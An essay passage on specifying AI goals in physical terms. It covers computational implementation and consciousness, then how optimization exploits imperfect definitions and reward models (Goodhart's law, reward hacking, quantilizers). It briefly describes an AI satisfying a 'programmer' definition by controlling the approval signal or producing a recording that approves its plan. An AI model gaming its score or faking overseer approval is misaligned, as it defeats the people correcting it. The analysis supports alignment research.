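Many philosophers and scientists hold instead that two systems have the same experiences if they carry out the same computations. If so, a physical goal could specify systems that run certain programs, whatever they are made of. The designer would then need a physical definition of running a program. Putnam, who had earlier proposed that pain is a functional state, came to think the obvious definition was worthless.

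In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Suppose the rule is to alternate between states A and B, and consider a rock at six successive moments. Light, heat and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice.

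| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ | r₅ | r₆ |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B |

If we define "A" as "r₁ or r₃ or r₅" and "B" as "r₂ or r₄ or r₆", the rock goes from A to B and back, as the rule requires. The same method works for an automaton that goes through the states of a human brain for a minute, since the rock only has to be in enough different states. If running the right automaton is enough for an experience, every rock has every experience. For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam argues that anything with the right behavior implements every automaton that would produce that behavior.

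The recipe and the existence argument both work because any grouping of microstates defines a function. A designer therefore needs a condition that excludes groupings like these.

Chalmers proposed a physical criterion in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Putnam's grouping of the rock's states describes only what the rock did. Chalmers argued that a system implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right transitions from states it was never in and for inputs it never received. He found that this condition is still too weak, because a rock with a reliable clock and a dial can meet it for any automaton without inputs. Each setting of the dial can stand for a different starting point.

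Chalmers therefore added a condition on structure. A computer's state combines the states of many parts, and each one must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. Those physical parts must also respond to one another as the program specifies. An automaton with ten on-off parts has 1,024 states, so ten separate pieces of the rock would have to behave correctly in all 1,024 cases. The six moments in the table provide only five transitions. For anything as complex as a brain, an accidental implementation is extremely unlikely.

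This is a good answer to Putnam, and a designer can use it, since the microstate and the laws of physics together determine what a system would have done. The designer still has to specify what counts as a separate part. Relying on events that never happen also raises a puzzle, which the philosopher Tim Maudlin described in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989). Two machines could go through exactly the same motions, except that one has extra machinery, idle throughout, for inputs that never arrive. On Chalmers's definition, only the machine with the extra parts runs the program, but Maudlin found it hard to believe that idle parts could determine whether a machine has an experience.

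In integrated information theory, Φ also depends on what a system's units can do, as well as on their current states. In a five-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues describe, Φ is a little over 10.79 when one particular unit is off but able to switch on. Fixing that unit permanently off lowers Φ to 3.31, even though every unit is in the same state as before.

### A utility function over programs

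Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021), discussed earlier, defines goals in terms of computations. An agent has beliefs about the physical world and about what every program would output, including programs it hasn't run. Its utility function depends on which facts about programs the physical world computes, and on what those facts are. The positions of particles matter only if they affect these computed facts. This is attractive for a goal that has to survive a revision of physics, because the list of possible programs stays the same.

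The framework needs a test for whether the world is running a program. Suppose program P outputs 0 or 1, and the agent believes that a lamp would be on if the output were 1 and off if it were 0. If the lamp is on, its state rules out an output of 0, so the framework counts the world as having computed P's output. If the agent instead believes that the lamp would be on in either case, the lamp's state doesn't show that P is running. Putnam's rock fails the test because its states would have been the same whatever the program's output.

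Kosoy's formal definition, the bridge transform, applies this test to all programs together by considering every way of replacing their outputs. Ten yes-or-no programs have 1,024 combinations of outputs, so there are 1,024¹⁰²⁴ ways to reassign them. Kosoy meant the definition as a theory of what an ideal agent would do, and nobody could compute it directly for a brain.

The test also limits what an agent can value, because it can establish that a program is running but never that one isn't. An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case that its beliefs leave open. If it disliked a certain computation, the worst case would always be that the computation was already running, and nothing the agent did would help. Kosoy therefore allows only utility functions that never go down when more computations run. Such an agent can want happy experiences to exist, but it can't want to prevent agony.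 Most people who care about experiences would consider that a serious defect.

The framework also doesn't specify which programs are experiences. A designer using it would have to supply a list or a rule, and specifying the program that constitutes a headache is no easier than writing down a condition on particles. Since the test is based on outputs, a designer who thinks experiences depend on how a result is reached would have to include the intermediate steps as programs too.

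### Creatures that share our functions but not our physics

Block argued in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002) that even if researchers had perfect versions of both approaches, one based on physical structure and one based on computation, they might still have no grounds for choosing between them. His example is Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*. Data acts like a person, and ordinary psychological descriptions fit him, but his insides are physically nothing like a brain.

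Each person knows that they are conscious and reasonably believes that other people are, because other people resemble them in both function and physical makeup. Data shares our function but not our physical makeup. All known cases of consciousness have both, so they provide no evidence about which one matters. Block thinks we have no conception of what would count as a reason for believing that Data is conscious, or that he isn't. Putnam's octopus is less of a problem because it at least has neurons.

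In the frog tank, the designer could separate two such candidates by looking directly at the state where they disagreed. Here nobody can look.

An argument from Chalmers could break the tie. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behavior never changes, so they go on reporting vivid colors. If the finished system had no experience, experience either vanished when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron or faded gradually while the person sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the finished system has the same experiences as the original brain.

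The fading argument gives some support to the computational view, but a supporter of integrated information theory can accept that experience would fade. The theory already implies that systems with the same behavior can differ in experience, and a person's reports would be wrong in the way the unfolding argument describes. The fading argument also applies only to systems that match a brain neuron by neuron. Data matches people at the level of beliefs, desires and actions, so the argument doesn't settle whether he has experiences.

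### If physics leaves experience out

The existence argument depends on the assumption that experiences supervene on microstates. Chalmers denied this in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), arguing that there could be a world physically identical to ours in which nobody has any experiences. In his view, our world has additional laws that connect physical states with experiences, just as it has laws that connect masses with forces. Aaronson similarly argues that if high values of Φ always came with experience, this would be a further fact about the world that nobody could deduce from Φ itself.

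A function that tracks experiences could still exist on this view. If the psychophysical laws assign one set of experiences to each microstate, step 1 of the existence argument holds for every world that shares those laws, and the goal doesn't need to work in worlds with different laws. But a designer would have to know the psychophysical laws, and complete knowledge of physics wouldn't reveal them.

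Physicalists reply that people can imagine a world without experiences only in the way that someone ignorant of chemistry can imagine water that isn't H₂O. On their view, experiences are physical or functional states, and no additional laws are needed. The dispute makes little practical difference to a designer, because either way someone has to find a bridge law, and the evidence for it is people's reports of their own experiences and measurements of their brains.

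A mistake in the bridge law would also be unusually hard to detect. If a goal uses the wrong theory of atoms, some experiment will eventually contradict that theory. But if physical causes fully explain what people do and say, two competing bridge laws can predict the same movements for every particle. A system could then learn all of physics and never find a reason to correct the law its designer gave it, unless physics worked differently inside conscious beings, a possibility Page raised.

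### How many experiences there are

Tegmark's candidate is an amount, so a designer would also need a rule for counting experiences. Nick Bostrom asked in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) whether a brain and its exact duplicate, going through the same states, would produce two experiences that feel the same or one experience with two physical bases.

Whether identical copies of an experience count separately can reverse a choice. Suppose a system can run either the same pleasant hour on 1,000 identical computers or ten different pleasant hours on ten computers. The first option contains 100 times as many pleasant hours if every copy counts, but the second contains ten times as many if identical copies count only once.

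Bostrom argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences. One reason he gives is that the universe may be so large that every possible human experience occurs somewhere. If duplicates added nothing, torturing someone in such a universe would make no difference to which experiences exist. Kosoy's framework counts duplicates only once, because its utility function depends on which facts the world computes, not how many times it computes them.

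Counting every copy has its own difficulties. If someone slowly splits a flat computer chip through its thickness into two thinner chips that both run the original program, one computer becomes two, but there is no obvious moment when the number changes. Bostrom considers related cases, in which components are unreliable or partly shared, and concludes that the number of identical experiences can be a fraction.

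Under integrated information theory, each set of units with the highest φₛ is one subject, so two separate brains are two subjects. The theory implies that if someone gradually added connections between them, the combined system would at some point have a higher φₛ than either brain, and the two subjects would become one. The merged subject's Φ would not simply be the sum of the original two. Six units arranged as three copying pairs have a total Φ of 12, while the six-unit lattice has 6,747, more than 500 times as much, so a goal of increasing total Φ would favor the single subject over the three.

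## Does a definition hold when a system searches for states that satisfy it?

People picked candle flames, spores and grids of logic gates to test a definition. A system that acts on a definition will tend to seek out whatever states satisfy it most easily. Those may be unlike anything people have encountered, so a definition can be right about every known case and still fail badly in use.

### One mistake in 10,000

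Suppose a designer wants a system to stock a pond with 1,000 live frogs as cheaply as possible. The system considers candidate arrangements of matter, checks each one against the designer's definition of "live frog", and builds the 1,000 cheapest that pass. One candidate in ten is a live frog, and all of these pass. One in 10,000 passes wrongly, such as a dead frog with a small pump in its chest. Someone who tests the definition on 1,000 random candidates has a 90% chance of finding no error.

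Suppose also that every wrong inclusion costs less than any live frog. On average, this is what happens as the search widens:

| Candidates searched | Live frogs found | Wrong inclusions found | Live frogs among the 1,000 chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 99% |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 10 million | 1 million | 1,000 | 0% |
| 100 million | 10 million | 10,000 | 0% |

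After the widest search, 99.9% of the candidates that pass are live frogs, but the system builds none of them.

This result depends on wrong inclusions and live frogs taking different amounts of effort to produce. If they took the same effort, about 99.9% of the chosen candidates would be live frogs, however wide the search. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives a similar result for a system that keeps drawing candidates until a check accepts one. With no limit on the number of draws, the chance that the accepted candidate is correct equals the share of correct candidates among all those the check would accept.

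A search picks the cheapest candidates that satisfy the definition, so the lowest costs matter more than the average. Suppose live frogs cost between $10 and $100, evenly spread, and things the definition wrongly includes cost between $20 and $40. The wrong inclusions are cheaper on average, but a search of 100,000 candidates finds 1,000 live frogs for under $20 each, so it chooses only live frogs.

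The share can also fall when costs are equal, if the system has to find something new each time. *NOVA* (2026), which is about AI systems that make discoveries, gives the invalid share of newly accepted items as approximately

δU / (rM + δU)

Here δ is the check's false-positive rate, U is the proportion of candidates that are invalid, r is the proportion of valid items that the check accepts, and M is the proportion of candidates that are both valid and new. In the pond, δU is one in 10,000. If the designer wants only species new to the pond, M might fall from one in ten to one in a million. The invalid share would then rise from 0.1% to 99%.

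### Unfamiliar realizers

Multiple realizability gives a search more ways to go wrong, because a thing that counts as money or as an organism can be physically unlike any earlier example. A wide search reaches both genuine members and fakes among these unfamiliar arrangements, and a definition drawn from familiar cases may not separate them.

Computer programs are a well-studied example, since very different programs can do the same job and programmers usually check them with a limited set of tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined language models that keep writing programs until one passes. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the harder tasks that remained, a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed on three sets of programming problems that a model's accuracy on a single attempt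 is strongly correlated with its false-positive rate. The error rate of a set of tests therefore depends on what a model proposes, so a designer can't measure it once and assume it will hold for a different search.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that an accepted answer to a mathematics problem is wrong:

(1 − α)ε / ρ

where α is the model's chance of answering correctly, ε is the check's false-positive rate and ρ is the proportion of answers that pass. If an answer passes only after N attempts, ρ is roughly 1/N. With ε at one in 10,000 and a model that is nearly always wrong, an answer that took 100 attempts has a 1% chance of being false, and one that took 1,000 attempts has a 10% chance. When human experts re-marked accepted answers, they too found that the share of false positives rose with the number of attempts.

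Wrong omissions also become more serious. If a goal counts only organisms with DNA, an organism without it adds nothing to the score, but the system could raise the score by using that organism's atoms to make frogs. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world with limited resources in which people value several attributes and the goal mentions only some of them. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the goal mentions.

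### Goodhart's law

This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law began as a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with this reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

The law has exceptions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a measure that is too high by the same amount for every option still ranks the options correctly, so choosing the highest score does no harm. Whether optimization does harm depends on how the measure's errors relate to what the search favors.

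Suppose a score is the sum of the true value, V, and an error, X. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of selecting for high scores depends on how common extreme errors are. If X is independent of V and extreme errors are very rare, as in a bell curve, demanding ever higher scores raises V without limit, provided that V has no upper limit. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of V, a very high score almost always comes from the error, and V is on average no higher than it would be without optimization. A penalty for departing from the system's original behavior doesn't reliably prevent this.

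Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that value and error are independent. When both follow bell curves and the value varies more, the true value still grows with the score. If the value has twice the variance of the error and the two are unrelated, for example, about two-thirds of a very high score is true value. But in an example where extreme errors are common and tend to come with low values, optimization drives the true value to its minimum. The pond resembles this example, because a candidate is attractive for what it saves by not being alive. Independence is therefore a doubtful assumption for most definitions of higher-level kinds.

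Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how few mistakes in a goal are enough for a catastrophe in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In one example, an agent controls two railroad switches with four possible settings. Its goal agrees with people's values about three of them but gives the highest score to the setting that makes two trains crash. One such mistake is enough in any finite world where people regard no state as perfect. If they regard some states as perfect, a goal guarantees the worst outcome only if it misjudges all of them. The goal "the pond holds 1,000 live frogs" is relatively safe because a vast number of states satisfy it, but subtracting costs may leave only a few best states.

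Cross and colleagues also consider a world described by the positions of a fixed number of atoms. However small the permitted error, some goal meets the standard but is still catastrophic, because it can have a very narrow spike at the worst state. They prove only that such goals exist, and accept that the one in their proof is not natural. The proof does not establish whether training or careful design would produce such a goal.

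Mentioning everything that people value isn't enough either. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but weighs them so differently than its owners do that it gives up satisfaction entirely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a score that mistakenly gives a small reward for an intermediate step. Reaching the real goal earns M but is followed by a very long wait, while the faulty score gives M/20 for each moment spent at the step before the goal. A system that maximizes the average score stays at that step forever.

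Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about people's preferences a goal must contain to be safe. Their lower bound is D/p bits, where p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, and D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. If D is 4 and p is one in a billion, the bound is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. They think realistic cases would require millions or billions of terabytes. But the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. An extended version assumes this only for outcomes in different clusters. People learn "frog" from a modest number of examples, so the bound probably overstates the difficulty for such kinds.

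### What happens to learned scores

Many AI developers train a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people will prefer, and then train another model to produce responses that it scores highly. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences and optimized responses against other reward models trained to imitate it. The stand-in's score first rose with the square root of the optimization effort, then stopped rising or fell.

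Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to this picture. They trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a much larger one, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The best true gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They also prove, for a simplified model, that the gain can grow no faster than roughly

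√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K, the search effort, is about the logarithm of the number of candidates. Ignoring constants, a search ten times as wide is worthwhile only with about ten times as many comparisons. When comparisons are the limit, doubling the gain possible with 1,000 of them would take a trillion.

Training a model against a faulty score can do a lot of damage. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model trained this way lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 new questions, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. Its answers also grew by 86 words on average and used more citations and legal jargon. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a revised prompt raised a score for a model's stated reasons from 23% to 80%, but the model had copied the expected wording and was no better at identifying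 defects.

Kwa and colleagues looked for the more extreme kind of failure in two reward models and found little sign of it. The scores suggested that extreme errors were rare, and a direct search for high-scoring text achieved only small gains. They caution that the errors are probably not independent of the true value.

### A correct goal that nobody can evaluate

Even a perfect physical definition would be impractical to evaluate exactly. A 20-gram frog contains about 2 × 10²⁴ atoms. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need 23 days to perform one operation per atom, and more than six million years to do this for 100 million candidates. No sensor could supply the atoms' positions either. A system with a correct goal would therefore have to estimate the goal's value from coarser models, and those estimates would contain errors.

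A search over many candidates selects the ones whose scores are most inflated by error. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. If 100 million candidates are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring one will appear more than five standard deviations better than it is.

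This problem is easier to correct than a wrong definition. A system with the right goal does badly by its own standard if it builds a dead frog, so it has a reason to examine promising candidates more closely. If the definition includes the dead frog with a pump, closer examination will only confirm that the candidate passes.

To decide where to look more closely, a system needs what Arbital calls a multi-level map, a model that can describe the same thing in atoms or in larger units as the task requires. Arbital describes the need for a mathematical account of how to assign probabilities to models with at least two levels. The lower level should need only partial detail, and evidence should be able to favor one map over another, so a single hand-made map wouldn't be enough. The page suggests starting with half adders, small circuits that add two binary digits, with arithmetic as the upper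 level and the circuit as the lower. According to the page, no proposal for such an account was known when it was written, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

Later work provides some of what is needed. The closure conditions that Rosas and colleagues published in 2024 establish when a higher level's future can be predicted without information from the lower level. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems identify summaries that must also appear in other models of the same observations. Neither result includes a rule for when a system should switch to a finer level. When a system is searching for states that satisfy a goal, a sensible rule would be to switch whenever a candidate looks unusually good for the resources it requires. For example, the frog with a pump may pass a check of how it moves, but a check of its tissues would show that it is dead.

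### Milder optimization

One reply is that the system shouldn't search so hard. Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of its options instead of taking the best one. In the pond, picking at random from the cheapest 1% of passing candidates would give about 90% live frogs, and picking from the cheapest 10% would give 99%. In general, quantilizing multiplies the chance of a wrong inclusion by at most 1/q.

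The method requires a set of options from which a random choice is usually safe, and it reduces mistakes but raises costs. It also works only if people can tolerate some mistakes. Ten wrong inclusions among 1,000 frogs would be far too many if even one would release a dangerous microbe into the pond.

The designer also has to decide how mild the optimization should be. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a weak condition, some goal containing very little information does better than no optimization if the designer limits the system by the right amount. Khalaf and colleagues find a good stopping point by testing, which requires true scores for the test cases. More optimization can help throughout, harm from the start, or change from one to the other. The best limit may be very low. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* finds that when a wrong program did four times as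 much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with free computing.

### Several definitions at once

A designer who is unsure which definition is right could require a candidate to satisfy more than one. Suppose two definitions each wrongly include one candidate in 10,000 and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would wrongly include only about one candidate in 100 million, so the widest search in the table would produce about 999 live frogs out of 1,000 instead of none.

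The benefit depends on the definitions' mistakes being unrelated. If both definitions rely on movement and a heartbeat, the pump wrongly satisfies both. Models of matter have shared mistakes in this way, with nearly all of them missing the same features of unfamiliar large molecules. Aouad and colleagues describe combining several reward models, and scoring uncertain responses pessimistically, as ways to reduce over-optimization. Requiring every definition to agree also removes protection from anything that even one of them leaves out, such as the organism without DNA.

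*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes testing such a set of definitions by training the system on some of them and checking whether it also does well on others it has not seen. This test can reveal that a system has learned the quirks of particular definitions, but it cannot detect a mistake that all of them share.

### Asking people

Arbital recommends that a system that is unsure what its goal refers to should ask its programmers instead of optimizing for a mixture of the possible meanings. In the two-definition example, the definitions would classify roughly 20,000 of the 100 million candidates differently. At a minute each, people could settle these in about 330 hours.

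For this to work, the system has to notice which cases are unclear, and people have to be able to judge them. People would never see the case that both definitions get wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular changes to an incomplete goal can guarantee improvement, but only if the system wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and leaves them able to change the goal. If the system can also hold fixed every attribute the goal omits, the process reaches the best possible state, but the system would first have to know what those attributes are. In practice, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

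The system also has to identify the people it should ask, and after a change in its model of physics, nothing might fit its definition of "programmer". Defining programmers by a signal from a particular keyboard or webcam avoids this problem, but lets the system answer its own questions by controlling the signal. Searching for states that satisfy the definition would make this worse, because the easiest thing to produce that counts as a programmer and approves the plan might be a recording.

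Arbital suggests identifying programmers as the agents who caused the system's code to exist, and treating the boundaries of the goal's categories as a historical fact that the system's later actions can't change. Identifying programmers is probably easier than defining organisms in general. A rule for whom to ask can be very strict, because leaving out most of humanity does little harm if a few of the right people remain. But the rule must almost never include an impostor, and must keep working when those people change jobs or die.
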